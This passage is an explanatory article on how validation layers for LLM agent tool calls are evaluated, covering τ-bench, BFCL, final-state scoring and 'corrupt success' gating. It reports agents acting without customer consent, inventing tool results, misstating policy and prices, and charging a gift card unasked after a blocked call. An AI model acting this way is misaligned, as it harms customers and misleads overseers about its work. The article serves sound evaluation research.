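# Measuring the tool-call errors that remain after semantic validation

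## What validation layers check and what counts as a residual error

An AI agent, in customer service or office work, is a language model connected to software it can operate, such as a booking system, a customer database or a payment service. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and ordinary program code carries out the request. Models get these calls wrong in many ways, so developers often add checks before the calls are run. Schema validation checks a call's form: whether the tool exists, and whether the arguments have the right names, types and formats. Semantic validation checks the meaning of a well-formed call by comparing it with the current data, the organisation's written rules (its policy), the conversation or earlier calls. An error that still occurs with the checks in place is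 a residual error. Researchers count residual errors in at least three ways, and the counts can differ widely.

### From proposed call to executed call

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. The model receives the policy as text and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a parameter schema. At every turn it produces either a message to the customer or a tool call. For a tool call, the surrounding program runs the matching function on the database and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next turn. The model has no other access to the data. Read calls such as `get_reservation_details` only fetch data, while write calls such as `cancel_reservation` change it.

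A validation layer examines a tool call after the model produces it and before the program runs it. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of open-source components from IBM Research and calls this point the pre-tool stage. SPARC, the component for this stage, checks the call's form against rules, uses language-model judges to assess (among other things) whether the argument values have any basis in the conversation, and automatically converts dates and currencies into the format the tool expects. A layer can block a call, alter it, or send it back with an explanation. Developers can build the layer into the agent's code, or operators can put it in a gateway that all calls pass through.

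The smallest version is a function that Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call a gate:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

A gate uses no language model and writes no data. If it rejects a call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result and can try something else. If a gate crashes, Reddy and colleagues let the call through, which leaves a small risk that an invalid call runs. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes guardrails verified in the proof language Lean, instead blocks any call whose effect the guard cannot determine, including some valid calls.

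### One cancellation, layer by layer

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) publishes the policy of an invented airline, and the airline's cancellation rules make a compact test case. The agent must get the customer's user id, the reservation id and the reason for cancelling. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand over to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason (health or weather).

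Suppose it is 15 May, and a customer holds two bookings to Denver. H7K2QD is an economy ticket for June, which she bought on 10 May without insurance. M4T9XB is a business ticket for July. Her plans have changed, and she asks the agent to cancel her Denver flight, meaning the one in June. That booking meets none of the four conditions, so for practical purposes it is non-refundable and the agent should refuse. Instead it proposes this:

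```json
{
  "name": "cancel_reservation",
  "arguments": {"reservation_id": "H7K2QD"}
}
```

The call passes schema validation. A version with the field misspelt as `resevation_id` would fail, because it would contain an unknown argument and lack a required one.

The next layer checks whether the requested record exists. If an agent asks for booking `H7K2QP` and there is no such booking, the request is well-formed, but a single lookup exposes the error. These errors were common in older models. Yao and colleagues counted 0.46 calls with non-existent identifiers per retail task for GPT-4o, and 2.08 for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

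H7K2QD exists, so the call moves on to the state conditions, which test whether the record's current state allows the operation. For example, a shop can exchange an order only after delivering it, and a gift card must have enough money on it. Here the customer has not flown any of the trip, so the call passes again.

The cancellation call fails the policy rules because the fare is economy, the booking is five days old, there is no insurance and the flight is still running. State conditions and policy rules draw on the same database, and the same code often checks both, as in the cancellation gate of Reddy and colleagues. The verdict also depends on when the agent makes the call. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) records a case in which the correct solution was to upgrade a basic-economy ticket and then change its flights. The agent requested the flight change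 first and the gate refused it, though the same request would have been valid after the upgrade.

Data alone does not always settle a policy question. If the customer had bought insurance, the answer would depend on her reason for cancelling, which appears only in what she wrote. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) splits the airline policy into 43 requirements and labels each by the information needed to check it. Only 14 can be checked from the call's arguments alone. The other 29, including all five that govern cancellation, need the conversation or the result of an earlier lookup. This division slightly understates what simple checks can do, since a gate can do its own lookup. According to the catalogue's labels, 10 of the 29 need only a record, and 19 involve the conversation.

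Consent is the clearest of those 19. The policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to the booking database and obtain an explicit yes. (The policy's examples omit cancellation, but Kang and colleagues apply the rule to every write call, as its general wording suggests.) Suppose the customer bought H7K2QD this morning, so she is allowed to cancel it and only her consent is in question. She asks what she would get back if she cancelled, and the agent cancels. The JSON is identical to what the agent would send after a clear yes. Kang and colleagues conclude that a check that receives only the call must return the same result in both situations, and so must be wrong in one of them. More elaborate rules over the arguments cannot help, because the arguments don't show whether she agreed. They also don't show whether the agent told her what she was agreeing to, and without that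 disclosure a yes counts for little.

The last layer checks a call against the history of earlier calls. Suppose the booking is eligible and the customer confirms, but the agent skips `get_reservation_details` and takes her word for when she booked. If she was right, the database still ends up in the correct state. This is called a near miss, which is a write call in a successful task that ran without the lookup the policy requires first. A check needs a log of the session to find it. A check also needs the log to enforce rules about repetition, such as the retail rule that the agent may use the exchange tool only once per order.

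Episodes recorded without a guard show how much the history layer matters. *LEANGUARD* replayed its rules over such episodes and found 33 forbidden calls that had run and changed data. Of these, 14 broke a state rule, 17 broke a temporal rule (one about the order of events) and 3 broke an outright prohibition, with one call breaking both a state rule and a temporal rule. A check limited to current data could not have caught roughly half of the 33.

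In one variant, the call passes every check but is still wrong. The customer has asked about "my Denver flight", and the agent looks up the wrong booking, M4T9XB. It lists the July dates and the business fare and asks for confirmation, and she says yes without reading closely. The call is well formed, the booking exists, nobody has flown it, business tickets are always cancellable, the customer agreed, and the lookup came first, but the call cancels the trip she wanted to keep. Yao and colleagues observed a similar case in their simulations, in which the customer approved a lamp that the agent had recommended without checking its features. No written rule forbids such a call, so a layer built from written rules cannot catch it.

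### Permissive tools and silent errors

Reddy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tool by what happens when no layer stops a forbidden call. A permissive tool runs any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. Their example is the airline's `cancel_reservation`, which confirms that the reservation exists and then sets its status to cancelled. The airline policy includes the warning "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met". A self-enforcing tool returns an error for a forbidden call and leaves the data unchanged. The retail cancellation tool does this if the order is no longer pending or the reason is not accepted.

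A self-enforcing tool returns an error message when a call breaks a rule, so the agent can correct itself. A permissive tool carries out a forbidden cancellation and returns a normal result, so the violation is silent and the agent may report success. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures of a cheap model, GPT-4o mini, on the airline tasks ended in wrong data without any tool error. That figure is an upper bound on silent violations, because a permitted call on the wrong booking, or a call that the agent never made, also leaves wrong data and no error message.

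It is better to describe a tool as permissive about a particular rule than as permissive overall. The airline's booking tool rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile but accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters. Yao and colleagues print the code of the retail exchange tool, which checks the order status, the items, their availability, the payment method and the gift-card balance. The tool's description instructs the agent to ask for explicit confirmation. Despite its other checks, the tool is permissive about consent because its code has no access to the conversation and cannot check whether the agent asked.

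### Three counts that go by the same name

"What remains" after validation can mean the forbidden calls that still run, the tasks that still fail, or the violations inside tasks scored as successes. These three counts can differ widely. In an invented example, 100 conversations contain at most one forbidden call each, and an added layer blocks every forbidden call and nothing else.

| | No layer | With the layer |
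|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that run | 25 | 0 |
| Tasks that fail | 40 | 38 |
| Successful tasks that contain a violation | 16 | 6 |

Of the 25 forbidden calls, 15 occurred in failed tasks. In 4 of those tasks the agent only needed to refuse, so blocking the call is enough to fix them. In the other 11 the customer also needed something else, and the agent resubmits the blocked call until the conversation runs out. The remaining 10 forbidden calls were cancellations without confirmation that happened to produce the right data. With the layer in place, the agent asks for confirmation and completes 8 of these tasks, but it gets stuck in the other 2, which had previously succeeded. The layer doesn't change the 25 failures that never involved a forbidden call (wrong booking, no call at all), so the number of failed tasks goes from 40 to 40 − 4 + 2 = 38.

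The other 6 violations among the successes are in what the agent said. For example, the agent offered compensation that nobody had asked for, which the airline policy forbids. A layer that examines write calls does not check such statements.

Reddy and colleagues describe an airline task in which the gate fired repeatedly while the agent failed all five attempts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full marks after processing a return without the customer's confirmation. A count of forbidden calls should also state whether its unit is calls or episodes, since the 33 calls in *LEANGUARD* fall in 28 episodes. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* counts "wrongful-write" episodes, in which the agent executes at least one write call outside the task's reference list. Such a call need not be forbidden, and cancelling M4T9XB is an example of one that isn't.

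### The setting: τ²-bench

Most of the experiments on these questions use τ²-bench, which Barres and colleagues at the company Sierra released in June 2025 as the successor to τ-bench. In each task, an agent with a written policy and a set of tools talks to a customer played by a second language model, which follows a script. The script gives the reason for the call, what the customer knows and how to respond to the agent's offers. In one airline task, the customer insists that someone has already approved a cancellation that the policy forbids. Airline and retail tasks are scored mainly on whether the database ends in the right state.

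There are three domains. The airline domain has 2,000 reservations, 6 write tools, 6 read tools and 50 tasks. Retail has 1,000 orders, 7 write tools, 6 read tools and about 115 tasks. Telecom has 114 tasks. Unlike in the other two, the customer also has tools, so the agent must talk the customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode or reseating a SIM card.

Kang and colleagues classify 24 of the 50 airline tasks as requiring refusal and 26 as requiring a change. An agent that writes nothing leaves the data correct in a refusal task, so a layer that blocked every write call would do very well on nearly half of the airline tasks and fail the rest. Retail has 107 change tasks and 7 refusals. For telecom they report 88 refusals and 26 changes, which is odd because telecom tasks are troubleshooting problems that have solutions. The refusal label there probably marks tasks in which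 the agent itself has nothing to write, so it would be unwise to treat those 88 as tests of refusal.

Some failures are caused by the benchmark rather than the agent. Barres and colleagues reviewed 100 airline conversations by hand and found 13 in which the simulated customer made a mistake serious enough to prevent a solution. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline set lists known grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on model training, used a τ²-bench release with more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks, and Sierra added further corrections from outside users in τ³-bench in March 2026. Because of these changes, failure rates from different releases are not directly comparable.

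## Scoring individual calls and scoring the final state

Counting residual errors requires a rule for deciding whether the agent made an error. Call matching compares each tool call with a reference call prepared in advance. Final-state scoring compares the data at the end of the task with the data that should be there, regardless of which calls produced it. The same conversation can pass under one method and fail under the other. Both methods depend on a reference, and if the reference is wrong, a correct agent appears to make errors that no validation layer could remove.

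### Matching a call against a reference

The standard call-matching test is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025). In its simplest form, a model receives a request and some function definitions and writes a call. The scorer parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, with the function name at the top and the arguments and their values below it. Comparing the raw text with a reference would be too strict, because equivalent calls can differ in spacing or argument order.

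The scorer then checks the tree. The function name must match the reference, every required argument must be present, and the call may not contain arguments the function does not declare. Each value must have the right type and appear on a list of acceptable values, so a reference can allow both "New York" and "NYC". If the request needs several calls at once, each reference call must have its own match among the model's calls. The comparison does not run any functions, so it scales easily to thousands of them.

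Call matching suits the study of validation layers in one respect, because a layer also evaluates each call individually, before the call runs. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) uses call-level references to test language models as judges of tool calls. One of its datasets, FC-RewardBench, contains a correct call and a wrong call from a real model for each of 630 requests. Another, FinTrace, pairs each of 2,334 correct calls on financial queries with a wrong version, made by a rule that changes one argument. Such artificial errors are easy to produce, but each affects only one argument, so a judge that catches them might still miss the errors that models make on their own.

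Long tasks are harder to score by comparing each call to a reference. The reference for the third call depends on the first two going as planned, so it may no longer apply if the agent took another route.

### Comparing the data at the end

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by scoring only outcomes. The benchmark has 690 office tasks, 26 tools and five simulated databases (calendar, email, web analytics, customer records and project management). For each task template, a function computes what the databases should contain afterwards. In one example, a user asks for a task on the "Front end" board. The agent writes "Front End", gets an error that names the correct board, and succeeds on the second try. A scorer that compares the list of calls could fail the agent for the extra call, even though the user got what they asked for.

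Styles and colleagues also report side effects, which are tasks where the agent changed the data in a way that doesn't match the expected outcome. GPT-4 completed 39% of the analytics tasks and caused side effects in 54%, so nearly all its failures there involved wrong changes to the data. It completed only 23% of the customer-record tasks but caused side effects in just 6%, so most of those failures changed nothing. This difference matters because a validation layer can stop a wrong write call but can't supply a missing one.

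τ-bench applies the same idea to conversations. For each task, Yao and colleagues store the write calls that a correct agent would make, and these determine the expected database. The score for one attempt is a product of two factors, each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the customer needed. In one retail task, the agent has to process the return of a water bottle and mention two amounts. The scorer searches its messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that processes the return correctly but leaves out one amount scores 0.

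An exact comparison works only if each task has one correct outcome. If the script doesn't say how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer may choose a different card each time, which changes the database. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked whether the tasks with low success rates were ambiguous.

BFCL added multi-step tasks in its third version. Salesforce, which has worked with the Berkeley team on the leaderboard, describes the scoring of these tasks as state-based. After each turn of the conversation, the scorer compares the state of the simulated system with a reference, which shows roughly where a run went wrong. In LLM Reference's copy of the April 2026 leaderboard, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 88.3% on one set of single-turn call-matching tests and 58.9% on the multi-turn tasks. Much of the gap presumably reflects harder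 tasks rather than stricter scoring, but a high call-matching score is a poor guide to how an agent performs over several steps.

State comparison can also be too strict. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) examined 50 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. The official scorer failed 25 of them and labelled 20 of those failures as state mismatches. Some were real errors, such as an action the agent never took. Others came from a difference in punctuation, from fields unrelated to the request, or from a run that ended before the agent could correct itself.

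A scorer can avoid some of this by checking only the expected changes. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares snapshots from before and after the task with a list of records that should have changed. Its tasks involve photos and screenshots, and the best of 12 models succeeded in fewer than half. In 53% of the failures, the agent followed the right steps but misread something in an image. A call based on a misread image can be well formed, and the mistake appears only as a wrong value in a record.

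### Where the two methods disagree

Suppose the customer with two Denver bookings now wants to cancel the July business trip, M4T9XB, and has clearly confirmed the cancellation. The reference contains two calls, one to look up M4T9XB and then one to cancel it.

| Agent's calls | M4T9XB afterwards | H7K2QD afterwards | Call matching | Final-state scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up M4T9XB, cancel M4T9XB | cancelled | active | pass | pass |
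| Look up H7K2QD, look up M4T9XB, cancel M4T9XB | cancelled | active | fail | pass |
| Look up H7K2QD, cancel M4T9XB | cancelled | active | fail | pass |
| Look up M4T9XB, cancel H7K2QD | active | cancelled | fail | fail |

The agent that looks up both bookings sensibly checks which one is in July. The agent that looks up only H7K2QD reads the wrong record, then cancels M4T9XB without checking whether the policy allows it. Strict call matching fails both agents and final-state scoring passes both, so neither method can be used to tell that the second agent succeeded only by luck.

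A looser form of call matching requires every reference call to appear but allows extra read calls, so the careful agent passes and the lucky one fails. It still needs a rule against extra write calls, and it can be unfair to an agent that gets the same information from a different tool.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of read and write calls in τ-bench runs with the number in a reference solution. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing write call was associated with 87% lower odds of success. For read calls the drop was 4%, which was not statistically significant. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because only write calls change the database. An unnecessary or missing read call can lower the score only indirectly, by leading to a wrong write call or a wrong answer. The regression is good evidence about where final-state failures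 come from, but it can't show that wrong read calls are harmless, since final-state scoring also misses rule violations in tasks it counts as successes.

### Repeated attempts and pass^k

Agents don't behave identically each time, and a company that handles the same request thousands of times needs to know how often the agent gets it right every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this purpose. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is:

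pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the c successful ones. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 5 attempts. For k = 1, the estimate is 3/5 = 0.6. For k = 2, both attempts succeeded in 3 of the 10 possible pairs, so the estimate is 0.3. For k = 3 it is 1/10, and for k = 4 it is zero.

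Squaring 0.6 would give 0.36, which is too high on average because it lets an attempt be paired with itself. The similarly named pass@k, common in coding tests, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same five attempts, pass@2 is 0.9.

A small improvement in the success rate of a single attempt can greatly raise the chance of several successes in a row. If a validation layer raises the chance of success on a task from 0.6 to 0.8, the chance of four successes in a row rises from 13% to 41%. A study that reports only the average success rate could therefore understate the value of a layer that catches occasional slips. It could also understate the harm of a layer that sometimes blocks valid calls, because occasional false blocks matter more as the number of successes required in a row grows.

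### Scoring without a database

Final-state scoring needs working tools and a database, which take a lot of effort to build. AppWorld, a simulated world of phone apps, took its developers 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, PayPal, 2026) proposes proxy state scoring, a less laborious substitute in which language models simulate the database.

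Each test starts from a scenario that lists the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the system's initial and expected final states, and the agent's expected behaviour. One model plays the customer and others play the tools. After every tool call, another model, the state tracker, reads the whole history and writes down what the database would now contain. A write call changes this state only if the tool reported success, and the simulated tools use the same state to answer the next call. At the end, a judge model compares the final state and the conversation with the scenario. It decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault.

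Chuang and colleagues report that the simulated tools invented information in 1.33% of runs and the simulated customer did so in 0.67%. The rate for tools rose to 3.61% when a weaker model tracked the state. Three people checked 50 of the tracker's intermediate states and found 92% of them correct. The paper reports agreement above 90% between the judge and human experts. Its appendix gives a stricter measure, the share of 50 conversations on which two experts and the judge all agreed, which was 82.7% for goal completion. The two figures are compatible because three parties agree less often than two, but the 82.7% better shows how much room there is for dispute.

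The scores also depend on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the OpenAI judge, GPT-5's completion rate fell from 85.8% to 75.8%, and a small Qwen model's fell from 65.6% to 53.8%. The five models tested ranked in the same order under both judges. Proxy state scoring therefore seems adequate for ranking agents, but it is poorly suited to measuring a residual error rate of a few per cent, because changing the judge alone can add ten points of apparent failures.

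Language-model judges can be unstable even when the model stays the same. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, a benchmark that relies on such a judge, 23 times with the same agent and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation comes from the agent, but the scorer also writes new grading criteria for every task on every run.

### Checking calls, data and answer together

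Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, built a validator that combines call matching with a check on state and a check on the final answer. It contains no language model. The tasks use simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools whose results a program can reproduce, so the validator can work out what a correct agent would have found. (The name is slightly confusing here, because Gurram's validator scores finished runs and doesn't block calls.)

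It has four components:

- T (tools): the agent ran every required call, and ran them in the required order where the order matters.
- P (parameters): the arguments of those calls match the reference, after the program evens out differences such as date formats and capital letters.
- S (state): the successful write calls are exactly the ones that the task needed. This applies only to tasks that change data.
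- A (answer): the final message contains every required value, and every temperature, price, date or similar value in it has a source in the correct tool results or the request.

A run is correct only if it passes every component that applies. Suppose a user asks for a meeting at three o'clock if the slot is free, and the slot is taken. T requires the agent to check the calendar before creating anything, and P requires it to check the right day. S requires that no new meeting exists afterwards, and A fails an agent that reports a successful booking. In the example with two Denver bookings, T and P together would pass the agent that looked up both and fail the one that looked up only the wrong booking.

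Gurram used the validator to re-score 33,583 recorded runs from 13 agents. Only 20,910 had logs of every step. The other 12,673 could only be scored with the answer check, which is more lenient. Of the runs that allowed both, 49.4% passed the answer check and 41.5% passed the full validator.

An earlier version of the study scored the same kind of runs by text matching. An answer counted as correct if its first 200 characters contained the first 20 characters of a stored reference text, or if it contained one of the first few longer words of that text. The reference texts were descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and none in the test sample contained a value that wasn't already in the request. An answer could therefore pass by mentioning Mumbai, even if it gave the wrong temperature. The earlier version also used a panel of three language-model judges, who were given the same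 reference texts.

| Model | Text matching | Panel of three judges | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 48.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60.8% | 20.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.3% | 30.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.6% | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% |

Each row compares the methods on the same runs (306 per model, except 35 for o3-mini). Gemini 2.0 Flash drops from 63.4% to 5.6% because it called no tool in 94% of its runs, and in many of those it invented a result. Text matching and the validator put 12 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order and 9 in the opposite order. This gives a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.14, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The comparison is more useful as evidence about scoring methods than about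 agents, because the models are old and the way the test software read their output made some of them look worse than they were.

Three annotators labelled 100 runs, and the validator could score 85 of these. It disagreed with the majority of annotators on 18. An adjudicator compared the disputed runs with the correct tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none, while two cases were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool. In four, it correctly declined to do something impossible, such as booking an occupied slot, but the annotators marked it wrong because the reference text assumed that the action had happened.

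The three annotators agreed on 91 of the 100 labels. Their agreement is weak evidence of quality because they all worked from the same poor references and made the same mistakes. The adjudication is also limited because it relied on one person, and because Gurram developed the validator while inspecting some of the same data.

Vaghasiya and colleagues combine methods differently in their benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Code checks the state after each turn, and a language model judges only what code can't check, such as whether the agent's explanation was adequate. The model can't overrule a failed check. Human experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and in all 19 disagreements the benchmark had failed a run that the expert accepted. All of the method's errors in this test therefore inflated the residual.

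### How a wrong reference becomes a false residual

Gurram's benchmark also stored a reference list of calls for each task. In 360 of the 945 tasks that the validator could check, this list contradicted the request. The program that generated the tasks often picked random values separately for the request and the reference, so a user might ask about one product while the reference listed another. In other tasks, the reference did not account for a condition such as "if it is in stock".

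Gurram therefore had the validator derive its references from the requests. Scoring the same agent behaviour against the stored references lowered average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5% but barely changed the order of the models (tau was 0.90). Bad references can therefore make the residual far too large even when the ranking is almost intact. None of 20 other changes to the scoring rules, such as how to treat time formats, moved accuracy by more than 2.7 points.

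Deriving references from requests isn't always possible. Gurram needed complete logs, tools that give the same result when rerun, and a separate parser for each of 38 task templates. A free-form conversation with a customer has no template to parse, so τ-bench and τ²-bench depend on people to write correct references.

The reference solutions contain errors as well. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench. In one retail task's reference solution, the agent exchanges an item for the identical item, which the policy forbids. In one airline task's, the agent sends the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the agent changes or cancels the booking. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out faulty airline tasks, including some with similar errors and some with requests that are impossible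 because they refer to past dates.

Errors like these are a particular problem for research on validation layers, because a layer will fail the task more often as it gets better at enforcing the airline policy. It would correctly block the certificate, but the final database would then differ from the reference, so the scorer would record a failure.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on retail. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked necessary detail, even though Yao and colleagues had used repeated trials to remove ambiguity. One customer has to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the scorer accepts only one.

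A simple calculation shows what this does to a measured effect. Let q be the share of tasks that a correct agent always fails because of the reference, and let e be the agent's true failure rate on the other tasks. Then:

measured failure rate = q + (1 − q) × e

With q = 0.3, as the airline ceiling implies, and e = 0.1, the measured rate is 37%. If a validation layer halves the agent's real errors, e falls to 0.05, but the measured rate falls only to 33.5%, a relative drop of less than 10%.

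The corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, changes both the references and the unclear instructions. GPT-5's score on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, so about three fifths of its apparent failures disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 51.3% to 72.1%, and a large Qwen model from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 went from the lowest score of the three to the highest, possibly because a model that follows the policy closely loses the most when the reference violates it. Since the gains differ this much between models, an analyst can't correct old results by subtracting the same amount from every model's failure rate.

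Scoring against a reference can also miss real errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts. For τ²-bench, they reviewed 112 runs of the model Kimi K2.6 and found 11 wrong verdicts, eight false failures and three false successes. In one false success, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human without processing either return. The run earned full marks because the expected final state was an unchanged database.

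One of the false failures came from the output check. A customer cancelled two reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost in total. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The scorer searched for "1628", a total that included the reservations she was cancelling. The agent scored 0 even though it had made all five expected calls and left the database in the correct state.

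### Corrected tasks and current scores

Barres and colleagues used the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues for the task corrections in τ³-bench. They removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, fixed impossible constraints and told the simulated customer what to do in situations that the old scripts didn't cover. New experiments should use the current release, which has 375 tasks and includes a new banking domain, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* page.

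The early scores are out of date. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline ones, and its retail pass^8 was about 25%. In March 2026, Sierra put text agents with reasoning at about 85%. A list of AI resources on Ecosyste.ms gives the top τ²-bench score in April 2026 as 89.2%, for Claude Mythos Preview among 38 models, and Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page marks the benchmark as saturated. The banking tasks were much harder at their release. An agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents, and the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the tasks. It solved only 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed, so search problems alone don't explain most of its failures.

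The leading model scores 89.2%, so it fails about 11% of the time. The eight false failures that Vaghasiya and colleagues found are 7% of the runs they reviewed. If the benchmark wrongly fails a similar share of the leading models' runs, more than half of their remaining failures are false. The 7% comes from one model and one set of tasks, so it is only a rough guide. Still, a researcher who reports a residual of a few per cent on τ²-bench needs to read the failed conversations, because they can't tell from the scores alone how many contain a real error.

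## Rule violations inside tasks scored as successes

Final-state scoring would give full marks to two careless agents from the cancellation example. The hasty agent cancelled H7K2QD when the customer had only asked about a refund, and the trusting agent accepted the booking date she gave without checking it. The check for required information in the agent's messages would not catch either error, and it does not detect false statements.

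The hasty agent may have cancelled a trip that the customer wanted to keep. The trusting agent did no harm, but it may skip the date lookup again. If it does so in 20% of cancellations, and 10% of customers give a date that wrongly makes the booking look eligible, then 2% of its cancellations break the policy. These violations won't affect the score if every customer in the test gives the correct date.

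### A score with six further checks

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term corrupt success for a task in which the agent reached the right final state but committed a violation on the way. To find such cases they multiplied the ordinary score U by six pass/fail checks:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

Every factor is 0 or 1, so one failed check cancels the success. The checks are:

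- Policy compliance (pc): the agent's actions and decisions followed the policy.
- Policy faithfulness (pf): the agent described the policy correctly.
- Execution consistency (ec): the agent did what it claimed to have done.
- Data faithfulness (df): the prices, dates and other details it gave match the tool results.
- Intent adherence (intent): the agent respected the customer's explicit wishes.
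- Question fulfilment (qf): it answered every direct question or explained why it could not.

Three models attempted the τ-bench airline and retail tasks four times each. GPT-5 then judged every run and was given the policy, the task's reference and the full transcript.

| Model and domain | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
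| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

On retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi under the ordinary score but lower under the gated one. Gating lowers GPT-5's retail pass^4 from 0.58 to 0.24, a much steeper drop than in its single-attempt rate, because a violation in any of the four attempts disqualifies the task. If violations were spread randomly across GPT-5's successes, the gated figure would be about 0.17 (0.58 × 0.73⁴), so the violations seem to cluster somewhat in particular tasks. GPT-5 succeeded without a violation at least once in four attempts on 87% of the retail tasks, so it can usually follow the rules but doesn't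 do so every time.

Cao and colleagues then read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline domain and sorted the errors. One case can contain several.

| Airline runs | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 200 runs (approximate) | 120 | 96 | 80 |
| Corrupt successes | 32 | 36 | 63 |
| Policy compliance errors | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| Policy faithfulness errors | 11 | 22 | 25 |
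| Execution consistency errors | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Data faithfulness errors | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| Intent or question errors | 4 | 1 | 6 |

GPT-5's most common error was to do or offer something the policy forbids, such as unauthorised compensation. Kimi mostly misstated the rules, and once told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that doesn't exist. Mistral often got facts wrong, for instance by quoting a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542.

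More than half of the errors (95 of 178) are false statements about the policy or the data, which a layer that checks only write calls cannot detect. The share is this high partly because a forbidden write call usually leaves the wrong data, so the task fails and is not counted among the successes.

Some of the errors do involve a write call, and these are hard for a validation layer to catch. A Mistral agent told a customer that an upgrade to economy would cost $69 more, and he agreed to pay that from his gift card. The tool charged $209. The upgrade was correct, so the final data matched the reference. The call included the new cabin and the gift card but no price, so a check on consent would have had to work out the real charge and compare it with the $69 he had agreed to.

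In two of Kimi's cases, the agent offered to charge a flight change to a travel certificate, and the customer accepted. The tool rejected the call because it does not accept certificates for flight changes. This prevented an invalid payment, but the agent then broke the consent rule by charging the customer's gift card without asking, and that call succeeded. A validation layer that blocks a call could lead an agent to take the same kind of shortcut, and final-state scoring would then count the result as a successful recovery.

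One GPT-5 case involves a call that changes no customer data. A customer claimed to be a Gold member, but the profile the agent looked up listed her as a regular member. The agent later transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". The colleague might well have relied on that summary and granted compensation the customer was not entitled to. The summary is an argument of the transfer call, so a validation layer could in principle compare it with the profile, but a layer that checks only calls that change the database would never examine it.

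### How much depends on the choice of rules

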